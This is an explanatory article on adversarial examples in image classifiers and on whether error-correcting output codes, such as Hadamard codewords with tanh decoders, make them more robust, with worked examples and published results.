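# Error-correcting and multi-way output codes as a defence against adversarial examples in image classifiers

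## What are output codes and adversarial examples?

An output code is a list of target vectors, one per class, that an image classifier learns to reproduce at its final layer. In the usual code for ten classes, each target has ten entries, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. An error-correcting output code uses longer vectors, chosen so that any two differ in many positions. The classifier can then get a few positions wrong and still arrive at the right class. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Since 2018, several groups have proposed output codes as a defence against adversarial examples.

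### From logits to a class

A neural network for images takes in pixel values and passes them through many layers of weighted sums. In an ordinary classifier the last layer produces one number per class, and these raw numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_M))

Here z_k is the logit for class k and M is the number of classes. Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph of a cat.

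| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | One-hot target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 1 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 |
| ship | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column is the one-hot encoding of "cat". Training compares it with the probabilities using the cross-entropy loss. For a one-hot target, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the photograph had shown a dog, the same output would have given a loss of 1.42. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target, which is −0.34 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for ship. Training adjusts the weights to push the cat logit up and the other two down. An attacker changes the pixels instead of the weights, using the same slopes in the opposite direction. The cat logit is 1.0 higher than the dog logit, and an attacker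 who closes that gap changes the classifier's answer.

### How small is a small change?

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x but that the classifier mislabels. The attacker may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or choose a specific one in advance (a targeted attack).

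Researchers commonly measure how close two images are by their L-infinity or L2 distance. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most experiments on codes use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with a standard L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. This limit allows all 3,072 colour values in an image to change at once, each by up to 8 of the original 255 steps. L2 limits vary more from paper to paper. Philippon and Gagné (2023) use 1.0 on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. That limit allows one colour value to change from 0 to 1, which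 the L-infinity limit forbids, but it doesn't allow all 3,072 values to change by 8/255, because the L2 distance would be about 1.74.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can fool a classifier. In a linear model, the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the n pixel values. If the attacker moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε and m, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.02, it is about 1.9, nearly twice the cat's lead. The paper argues that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

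### How attacks find these images

Their attack follows directly from that argument. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one full-sized step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

With ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

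Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same thing in many small steps. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of x, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's signs, clips the result if it exceeds that distance, and repeats with a new gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 20 steps of 2/255 as their hardest test on CIFAR-10. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the final points were far apart. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They examined only ordinary softmax classifiers, and they allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

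Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f = max( (largest logit other than t) − (logit of t), −κ )

A search over the constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. The function f is the margin loss. For the cat photograph with "dog" as the target, it starts at 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and reaches zero when the dog logit equals the cat logit. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the dog logit leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended. Researchers have since used the margin loss in other attacks, often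 running PGD with it in place of cross-entropy.

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, who has neither weights nor gradients, can query the model repeatedly and use its answers to search for an adversarial image. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, crafting an adversarial image on it, and submitting that image to the target. Transfer works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues stressed, networks with different architectures and training sets often misclassify the same adversarial images. Transfer attacks are still weaker than white-box attacks. One of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 networks kept 45.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, 64.2% when the images came from an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% when they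 came from a copy with ordinary training. Robust accuracy (the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack) is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack and the perturbation limit are also reported.

### Adversarial training

That hardened network was the product of adversarial training, still the defence against which researchers measure the others. The idea is to train on adversarial examples of the current network, made afresh as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a nested problem:

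minimise over the weights the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss at the image PGD has found. How well this defence works depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cut a network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% by mixing such images into training. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation limits, networks trained this way learn to handle FGSM but have no resistance to PGD.

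Adversarial training requires more computation and loses some accuracy on clean images. The seven-step PGD they used in training adds seven gradient calculations for every batch of images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. These figures date from 2017, and later adversarially trained networks have passed them. Output codes are attractive by comparison because changing the target vectors adds almost no computation.

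### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no adversarial example exists within the limit, or because the gradients are useless, which is called gradient masking. If every logit is multiplied by 200, the cat photograph's logits become 400, 200 and 20. The ranking of classes stays the same for every image, so the adversarial examples don't change. But softmax now assigns "dog" a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds it to zero. The loss and its gradient then become zero too, so PGD on the cross-entropy loss fails and the network looks invulnerable. The margin loss still has a usable gradient because it skips the softmax.

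Saturation of this kind is one of several causes of useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues also list steps that have no derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. For steps without a derivative, they devised Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the real network forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation of that step only when computing the gradient. They examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on useless gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks good at first and is later broken.

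Something is wrong with the evaluation of a defence if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random guessing finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks do not, or accuracy stays high even when the attacker may change the image a great deal. The last sign is particularly clear because an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, which no classifier can label better than chance.

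Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because an untested attack could still break it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. For this reason, reviewers now expect an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the particular defence under test.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, is a common minimum standard for testing defences. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate tables for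 L-infinity and L2 limits on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a good AutoAttack score for an unusual output layer is best treated as preliminary evidence of robustness.

### Error-correcting output codes

Output codes predate the work on adversarial examples. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri used them to reduce classifiers' mistakes on ordinary new data, not for security. They treated learning as a communications problem in which the identity of the correct class has to travel through a noisy channel made up of limited training data, poorly chosen features and an imperfect learning algorithm. Engineers protect messages on such channels by adding redundancy, and the same can be done for class labels.

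Each class receives a codeword, a string of bits, and the codewords stacked as rows form the codebook. Each column defines a yes-or-no task. In one of Dietterich and Bakiri's codebooks, with 15 bits for the ten handwritten digits, the first column happens to separate even digits from odd ones, and the last separates the digit 1 from everything else. A learning algorithm solves each of the 15 tasks separately, or a single neural network solves them all with 15 outputs. To classify a new image, the decoder collects the 15 answers into a string and picks the class with the nearest codeword. If the answers are bits, the decoder uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. Dietterich and Bakiri instead kept the outputs as probabilities and added up the absolute differences.

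The tolerance for errors comes from the minimum distance d, the smallest Hamming distance between any two codewords in the book. If t bits come out wrong, the output lies at distance t from the correct codeword and at distance d − t or more from every other one. The correct class is the unique nearest as long as t is smaller than d − t. The code is therefore certain to correct any

⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The 15-bit digit code has d = 7 and corrects three. Two one-hot vectors always differ in exactly two positions, so d = 2 and the formula gives zero.

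The method worked for its original purpose. With decision trees, it significantly beat direct multiclass learning on six of eight datasets and tied on the other two. On one of the eight, pronouncing English text, it got 74.3% of letters right, compared with 70.0% for direct multiclass learning. With neural networks, it beat one-hot targets on four of five datasets, significantly on three.

### An example with four classes

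Hadamard codes are a popular choice for the codebook. Their codewords are mutually orthogonal rows of +1 and −1, so any two differ in exactly half their positions. Four rows of length 8, with −1 written as 0, give a codebook for four classes in which every pair of codewords is at distance 4.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
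| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Column 7 separates animals from vehicles, and column 8 separates cats from the other three classes. Column 1 has the same value for every class, as in any Hadamard code in standard form, so it can't help tell the classes apart. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, delete this column. Dietterich and Bakiri exclude constant columns and count a column and its complement as one, which leaves 2^(k−1) − 1 usable columns for k classes. For four classes that is seven, so the remaining columns here are all the usable ones.

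According to the formula, a code with d = 4 can always correct one wrong bit. Suppose the image shows a dog and the network first gets only bit 2 wrong, then bits 2 and 8, then bits 2, 8 and 4.

| Wrong bits | Output | Distance to cat | to dog | to ship | to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11101010 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 8 | 11101011 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 8 and 4 | 11111011 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

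After one error, the output is still clearly nearest to "dog". After two, it is equally close to "dog" and "cat", so the decoder can only choose between them at random. After three, it is one bit away from "cat", so error correction helps the attacker by changing that last bit.

A coded output also requires a different attack, because the margin loss is defined for one logit per class, with the largest winning, and here there are eight outputs for four classes. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) replaces logits with distances, so the attack shrinks the distance from the output to the target's codeword until it is no greater than the distance to any other codeword. Rounding the outputs to strict bits before decoding would also hinder the attack, since rounding has no useful gradient, but an attacker can skip the rounding and attack the unrounded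 values.

### Perturbation as noise

The case for using codes as a defence rests on an analogy. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Verma and Swami compared the class label to a signal and the adversarial perturbation to a noisy channel. If codewords are far apart, the perturbation has to corrupt many bits before the label changes, whereas with one-hot targets a large enough change to a single logit may change the label. They reported strong results, but later attacks largely defeated the defence.

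Verma and Swami conceded in a footnote that adversarial perturbations, unlike the noise in coding theory, are not random. The four-class example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If three of the seven working bits failed at random on the dog image, another class would be strictly nearest in 12 of the 35 possible cases. An attacker who can flip any three bits can always choose one of those 12.

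I think the more serious gap lies elsewhere, though.

The guarantee of ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ corrections holds even when an attacker chooses which bits are wrong, but it doesn't limit how many are wrong. Coding theory assumes that errors are few because an engineer can measure the channel and choose a code to suit it. No comparable measurement gives the maximum number of bits an attack can flip when it may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Philippon and Gagné write that the ensemble withstands an attack only while the number of fooled bits stays within the code's limit.

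Errors in different bits are also not independent. Dietterich and Bakiri warned that their method would fail unless errors in different positions were fairly independent, which is why they also wanted the columns of the codebook to differ as much as possible. Every binary classifier receives the same adversarial image, and when the classifiers share layers, one distorted feature can cause errors in many bits at once. Kumoi and colleagues analysed the effect of this dependence under random noise. When the noise in each bit is independent, a coded classifier's extra error, compared with the best possible classifier, shrinks exponentially as the minimum distance grows. But if the noise acts on whole classes, so that the same disturbance affects every bit involving a class, the extra error never vanishes, whatever the codebook. Their model contains no attacker, but a perturbation that makes a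 dog look somewhat like a cat resembles noise on whole classes much more than independent noise in each bit.

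## How does a different code change the geometry of the final layer?

Verma and Swami backed the noise analogy with a geometric argument. Each set of logits is a point in logit space, the decoder divides that space into one region per class, and an attack pushes an image's point across a boundary. They argued that softmax with one-hot targets leaves confident right answers and confident wrong ones close together, and that longer codewords with a different decoder put a wide buffer between them. The buffer does exist in logit space, but whether an attacker has to change the image more to cross it depends on how the network turns pixels into logits.

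### Two decoders

Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Verma and Swami's decoder instead passes the logits z through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and then compares the result with each codeword. Class k of M gets the probability

p_k = max(tanh(z) · C_k, 0) / [ max(tanh(z) · C_1, 0) + … + max(tanh(z) · C_M, 0) ]

C_k is the codeword for class k, with entries +1 and −1. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the output and the codeword entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the two have the same sign in most positions. The max turns negative values into zero, since a probability can't be negative. For codewords made of 0s and 1s, the logistic function replaces tanh because its values lie between 0 and 1.

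If the logits are large, tanh is close to +1 or −1 in every position, and the inner product is the number of bits minus twice the Hamming distance. The most probable class is then the one with the nearest codeword. For the dog image and the 8-bit codebook of the previous section, the decoder gives these probabilities:

| Wrong bits | cat | dog | ship | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
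| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 8 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

One wrong bit halves the probability of "dog", but "dog" is still three times as probable as any other class. The top row depends on the codewords being orthogonal. Verma and Swami wanted an output that exactly matches a codeword to give that class a probability of 1, but positively correlated codewords would leave some probability for other classes.

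### Is softmax certain almost everywhere?

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, both probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 only if the logits differ by less than about 2.2. These points form a band along the diagonal where the logits are equal. The band covers about 21% of a square that runs from −10 to 10 on both axes, and about 2% of a square ten times as wide. Verma and Swami conclude that softmax is "certain almost everywhere in logit space". They call this a fatal flaw because the classifier will often be confident about adversarial images too.

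For comparison, they keep the two one-hot codewords but switch to the logistic decoder. Wherever both logits are well above zero, both outputs are close to 1, so each class gets a probability of about one half. The uncertain region now covers the whole quarter of the plane where both logits are positive.

Suppose a photograph has a logit of 6 for its true class and −6 for the wrong one, and an attacker raises the wrong logit to 10. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 98%, and the logistic decoder gives it 50%. Verma and Swami infer that an attacker who wants a confident error has to both lower one logit and raise the other. Under their formula, though, lowering the true logit can be enough. If it falls from 6 to −10 and the other stays at −6, both decoders give the wrong class 98%, because the logistic function is almost exponential far below zero and the decoder therefore behaves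 like softmax there.

A more serious limitation is that the label changes at the same point under both decoders. The logistic function always increases, so the larger logit produces the larger output. If the correct class has a logit of 6 and the wrong class has 10, the wrong class still gets the higher probability, 50.06% to 49.94%. The extra uncertainty therefore doesn't improve robust accuracy by itself, and would help only a system that withholds its answer when confidence is low.

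Longer codewords move the decision boundaries. Verma and Swami illustrate this with 32 classes and a 32-bit Hadamard code. They hold 29 logits at +3 or −3 to match the codeword for class 0, and vary the other three. Under softmax, raising one wrong logit far enough takes the probability of class 0 to nearly zero. Under the Hadamard decoder, completely reversing one bit reduces that probability to 30/62, or about 0.48, while no other class gets more than about 0.03. Class 0 still has the highest probability if all three bits reverse, because every other codeword differs from its codeword in 16 bits.

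### How far apart can codewords be?

Verma and Swami chose their codes with the help of the Plotkin bound, a theorem from coding theory. For M classes and N bits, the minimum Hamming distance d satisfies

d ≤ ⌊ (N/2) · M/(M − 1) ⌋

Any two rows of a 16-bit Hadamard code differ in exactly 8 positions, and no other 16-bit code for ten classes has a larger minimum distance. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and one column of the codebook separates at most 25 of them, when it splits the classes five and five. Sixteen columns therefore give at most 400 separations, an average of 8.9 per pair, so at least one pair differs in 8 positions or fewer. By the formula that Dietterich and Bakiri used, a minimum distance of 8 is enough to correct three wrong bits.

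The last column of this table gives a different measure, the Euclidean distance between two codewords divided by their norm, or Euclidean length.

| Code for ten classes | Bits | Hamming distance | Plotkin bound | Wrong bits corrected | Euclidean distance / norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Hadamard | 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Hadamard | 32 | 16 | 17 | 7 | 1.41 |
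| Hadamard | 64 | 32 | 35 | 15 | 1.41 |

The 64-bit code is sixteen times better than one-hot by Hamming distance, but the two are equal when the Euclidean distance between codewords is divided by their norm. A one-hot vector has a norm of 1, and two of them lie √2 apart. A 16-bit codeword of +1s and −1s has a norm of 4, and two that differ in 8 positions lie √32, or 5.66, apart. The ratio is √2 in both cases, as it is for any two orthogonal codewords of equal norm, because they form the short sides of a right-angled triangle and the distance between them is the hypotenuse.

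Other arrangements do only slightly better. Take M vectors with a norm of 1. Their sum can't have a negative squared norm, which implies that the average inner product between two of them is at least −1/(M − 1). Some pair must therefore lie no further apart than

√( 2M / (M − 1) )

For ten classes, this limit is 1.49, about 5% more than √2. The vectors that reach it are the corners of a regular simplex, the equivalent in higher dimensions of an equilateral triangle. The Plotkin bound gives the same limit for binary codes, so adding bits can't raise the ratio above 1.49 either. The 16-bit Hadamard code has one column with the same value for every class, and deleting that column alone raises the code's ratio to 1.46.

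Even the 5% depends on the choice of origin. Subtracting 0.1 from every entry of the ten one-hot vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged but reduces their norm from 1 to 0.95, so the ratio of distance to norm also becomes 1.49. One-hot codewords are therefore a simplex code with a shifted origin. The shift doesn't affect the predicted class, because it changes every class's inner product with the output by the same amount.

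Yu, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors*, also argue for a relative measure. They studied networks whose stored weights contain random errors because of faulty hardware. They call the usual intuition that greater distance between codewords brings robustness "somewhat imprecise", and prove a guarantee that depends on the distance divided by the square root of the number of bits. That square root is the norm of a codeword made of +1s and −1s.

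### A coded layer is still a linear classifier

There is a more direct way to see how little the codewords change, if one leaves out the tanh for a moment. Let h be the features, the numbers that the final layer receives from the rest of the network, and let that layer compute the output g = Wh + b, with one entry per bit. The squared distance from the output to a codeword is

‖g − C_k‖² = ‖g‖² − 2 g · C_k + ‖C_k‖²

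The first term is the same for every class. So is the last, provided that all codewords have the same norm. The nearest codeword is therefore the one with the largest inner product, which works out as

g · C_k = (C_k W) · h + C_k · b

Here C_k W is a list of weights, one per feature, and C_k · b is a constant, so each class gets a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in an ordinary final layer with one logit per class. Multiplying the codebook by W turns a 16-output layer for ten classes into a ten-output layer that gives the same label to every image, including every adversarial image. Conversely, if the codewords are orthogonal, setting W to CᵀV/N reproduces an ordinary layer with weights V.

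The decision depends only on the output's inner products with the codewords, so any part of the output orthogonal to all of them has no effect. Ten linearly independent codewords span ten dimensions, so six dimensions of a 16-bit output and 54 of a 64-bit output don't affect the choice of class.

Two layers that can represent the same classifiers could still end up with different ones after training. In some models they don't. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *HiER-BLS*, analyse broad learning systems, which are shallow networks whose final weights come from a formula instead of gradual training:

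W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀ T

A contains the features of all the training images, T contains their targets, I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Because the targets appear only at the right-hand end of the formula, replacing one-hot targets T with coded targets TC multiplies the weights, and therefore every output, by the codebook C. If the one-hot version gives an image the list of class scores f, the coded version gives it the scores f CCᵀ.

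For orthogonal codewords of +1s and −1s, CCᵀ is N times the identity matrix. This multiplies every score by N, so training this model with a Hadamard code instead of one-hot targets doesn't change its predictions. If codewords are correlated, each class's score also includes multiples of the other classes' scores, which can change the ranking. A simplex code preserves the ranking because every pair of its codewords has the same correlation, so all the scores are scaled and shifted equally.

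Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, which behave like linear models during training. In that setting, using a code only replaces the one-hot decoder's Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance, which weights directions differently according to the correlations between codewords. They add that nearly orthogonal codes generally perform about as well as one-hot targets when the weights contain no errors.

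### What the code can still change

These results apply to fixed features or to very wide networks. In an ordinary deep network, the code can also affect the features, because the gradients that train the earlier layers pass through the final layer.

One difference is the loss. According to *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024), coded classifiers usually train with a hinge loss, which sums max(1 − c_i · tanh(z_i), 0) over the bits, where c_i is the correct value of bit i. This loss pushes each bit separately towards its correct sign, whereas cross-entropy only pushes the correct logit above the others. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change softmax or its loss, but it could flip many bits of a coded output. The hinge loss also pulls the output towards zero in the dimensions that don't affect the decision, since the codewords have no component there.

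The tanh is the other obvious change, and it breaks the equivalence with a linear layer. At a logit of 3 or −3, its slope is only 1% of its slope at zero, which shrinks the gradients available to training and can also obstruct an attack. The tanh also limits the influence of any single logit. In the 16-bit Hadamard code, a competing codeword differs from the correct one in eight positions. If every logit is +3 or −3 and agrees with the correct codeword, an attacker could reach a tie without tanh by moving one of those eight logits from 3 to −21. With tanh, changing only three logits can't produce a tie, however large the changes are.

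But the attacker's shortest path to a tie is to bring all eight logits to zero, which requires a Euclidean change of only 3√8, or about 8.5. The tanh doesn't lengthen this path, because tanh(0) is 0. With one-hot codewords and logits of the same size, the attacker brings two logits to zero, a change of 3√2, or about 4.2. At a fixed size per logit, the Hadamard code therefore doubles the distance an attack has to cover in logit space.

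### From logits back to pixels

Verma and Swami's argument that this matters for images uses the Jacobian J, the matrix that records how much each logit changes when each pixel value changes. For a small image perturbation δx, the change in the logits is approximately J δx, and so

‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

The norm ‖J‖ is the greatest factor by which the network can stretch a small perturbation. If ‖J‖ is the same for both codes, doubling the required logit change doubles the minimum image change that this inequality allows. Verma and Swami assume that ‖J‖ is comparable across decoders and codes, and say they observed this on several datasets.

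Without that assumption the argument fails. Repeating each one-hot bit four times gives a ten-class code with 40 bits and a minimum distance of 8, which in theory corrects three wrong bits. A network can produce this output by computing its usual ten logits and copying each of them four times. An attacker then has to move twice as far in logit space, but the Jacobian's norm also doubles because it contains four copies of every row, so the same image perturbation succeeds. A similar cancellation occurs when a linear layer with orthogonal codewords replaces an equivalent one-hot layer on the same features.

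A single norm is also too crude a measure of the attacker's effort, because a network can be very sensitive in one direction of logit space and much less so in another. Tondi and colleagues derive the smallest perturbation, in L2 distance, that produces a given logit change δz. As long as the network is approximately linear around the image, it is

‖δx‖ = √( δzᵀ (JJᵀ)⁻¹ δz )

Suppose the network stretches perturbations tenfold in one direction and not at all in another. A boundary 5 away in logit space along the first direction then takes a pixel change of 0.5 to reach, while a boundary 1 away along the second takes a pixel change of 1, so the nearest boundary in logit space is not the easiest to reach. Under nearest-codeword decoding, the target class wins if the output satisfies a set of linear inequalities. To account for the stretching, the attack looks for the output that satisfies them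 with the smallest pixel change. It computes the corresponding change to the image and, if the linear approximation is too inaccurate, takes a smaller step and repeats the calculation.

The formula also shows why the independence of bits matters so much. Suppose every logit is equally sensitive to the image, and let ρ be the similarity between any two logits' gradients, measured in the directions that help the attacker. At ρ = 0 each logit needs its own perturbation, and at ρ = 1 one perturbation moves them all. For logits that start at +3 or −3, the two attacks above then require perturbations of the following sizes.

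| Gradient similarity ρ | One-hot, 2 logits to move | Hadamard, 8 logits to move | Advantage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | none |

The table assumes the same similarity for both codes, which may not hold in real networks. Still, it suggests that moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of the larger Hamming distance.

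Verma and Swami wrote that correlated errors reduce the effective Hamming distance, and they divided the bits among four networks with no shared weights. Each network computes a quarter of a Hadamard code's bits, but those bits, four per network in a 16-bit code, can still fail together. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) also addresses correlation through the design of the codebook. It treats each column as a way of sorting the classes into two groups, and looks for codebooks in which the groupings differ as much as possible while the codewords stay far apart. Correlation is also a problem on faulty hardware. *COLA*, by Yu, Lyu and colleagues, connects it with coded networks' lower accuracy on defect-free hardware and with the lack of any guarantee that a stronger code will do better.

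### Random errors in the weights

Hardware faults are nevertheless a problem that codes suit much better than adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of disturbance in a bound on how far the output of a broad learning system can move. Let a be the features of an image, let ε_a be the largest possible error in those features, and let ε_W be the largest possible error in the final weights W. For a code with N bits,

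output change / √N ≤ [ ε_a ‖W‖ + (‖a‖ + ε_a) ε_W ] / √N

The predicted class cannot change if the right-hand side is smaller than the distance from the output to the nearest boundary, also divided by √N. When the output matches its codeword, this scaled distance is 0.71 for any orthogonal code of +1s and −1s.

An adversarial image changes the features, so its effect appears in ε_a. With orthogonal codewords, ‖W‖ grows in proportion to √N, and the first term in the bound doesn't depend on the number of bits in the code. The effect of a weight error of fixed size ε_W does shrink as the code gets longer.

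The advantage is clearer when errors are random and independent, because the extra bits average them out. If every final weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, every output receives independent noise with standard deviation σ‖a‖. The total displacement grows in proportion to √N, as does the distance between codewords. But the displacement points in a random direction, and only its component towards a competing codeword can bring the output closer to that codeword than to the correct one. This component has a standard deviation of σ‖a‖ for any number of bits, while the boundary lies at a distance of √(N/2). With σ‖a‖ = 1, the chance that a given wrong class outscores the correct one is about 1 in 430 for a 16-bit Hadamard code and about 1 in 32,000 for a 32-bit one.

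Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the code length and adding Gaussian noise to trained weights on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes). Without noise, accuracy soon levelled off as codes got longer. Under the strongest noise, it kept rising over a wider range of lengths, and the longer codes beat one-hot targets on all four datasets. On MNIST, however, the shortest code did worse than one-hot targets under the strongest noise.

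This averaging does not stop an attacker who changes the image, because the altered features reach every output through weights derived from the same codebook. If the attack changes the one-hot scores from f to f′, it also changes the coded output from fC to f′C. With a Hadamard code, the decoder then picks the same wrong class the one-hot version would have picked.

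## What did the first error-correcting classifiers report?

Verma and Swami's experiments, presented at NeurIPS in 2019, suggested that codes help much more than the geometry implies. They trained deep networks with coded outputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 32-bit codewords kept 57.4% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.031. Their baseline, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47.0% with 17 times as many parameters. The following year, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the coded classifier's accuracy to under 5% with an attack adapted to the defence. The original tables are still worth reading because they include tests of partial versions of the design.

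### Codewords divided among networks

The design combines the tanh decoder from the previous section with Hadamard codewords of 16, 32 or 64 bits. A 16-bit Hadamard matrix has 16 rows, but both datasets have only ten classes, so Verma and Swami used the first ten rows and left a more careful selection to later work.

The last part of the design is an ensemble of four separate networks, each of which produced 4 bits of the 16-bit code, 8 of the 32-bit code or 16 of the 64-bit code. For comparison, Verma and Swami also divided the ten one-hot outputs between two networks. The parameter counts agree with this description. On CIFAR-10, every ensemble has exactly 500,864 parameters per network plus 19,625 per output.

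Verma and Swami separated the networks because correlated errors can weaken the code. With the 16-bit code, the correct codeword differs from any other in 8 positions, and an attacker has to reverse 4 of them to reach a tie. If all bits were independent, the attacker would have to fool each of those 4 separately. But if fooling a network let the attacker set all of its bits at once, fooling two of the four networks would be enough, because some two must hold at least half of the 8 positions. Two would also be enough with 32 or 64 bits, although with independent bits the attacker would have to fool 8 or 16. In this extreme case, a longer code adds no protection, and only the number of networks matters.

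Correlation between logits also makes the attacker's search easier. Verma and Swami pointed out that the loss tends to rise fastest in directions that change several correlated logits together, and gradient-based attacks follow those directions.

They expected the networks to make different mistakes because each column of the codebook defines a different task, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble all solve the same one. They therefore added no other source of diversity, such as training each network on different features. But if they used the standard construction of a Hadamard matrix, half of the tasks were near-duplicates of the other half. In the first ten rows of that matrix, columns 9 to 16 repeat columns 1 to 8 for the first eight classes and flip their signs for the last two, which in CIFAR-10 are ship and truck.

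### Results under PGD

The table gives robust accuracy under white-box PGD, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The parameter counts are for CIFAR-10.

| Output and decoder | Networks | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 1 | 0.78 | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| One-hot, logistic | 1 | 0.78 | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| 16-bit Hadamard, tanh | 1 | 0.78 | 9.9% | 42.1% |
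| One-hot, logistic | 2 | 1.20 | 10.0% | 38.2% |
| 16-bit Hadamard, tanh | 4 | 2.32 | 51.5% | 92.9% |
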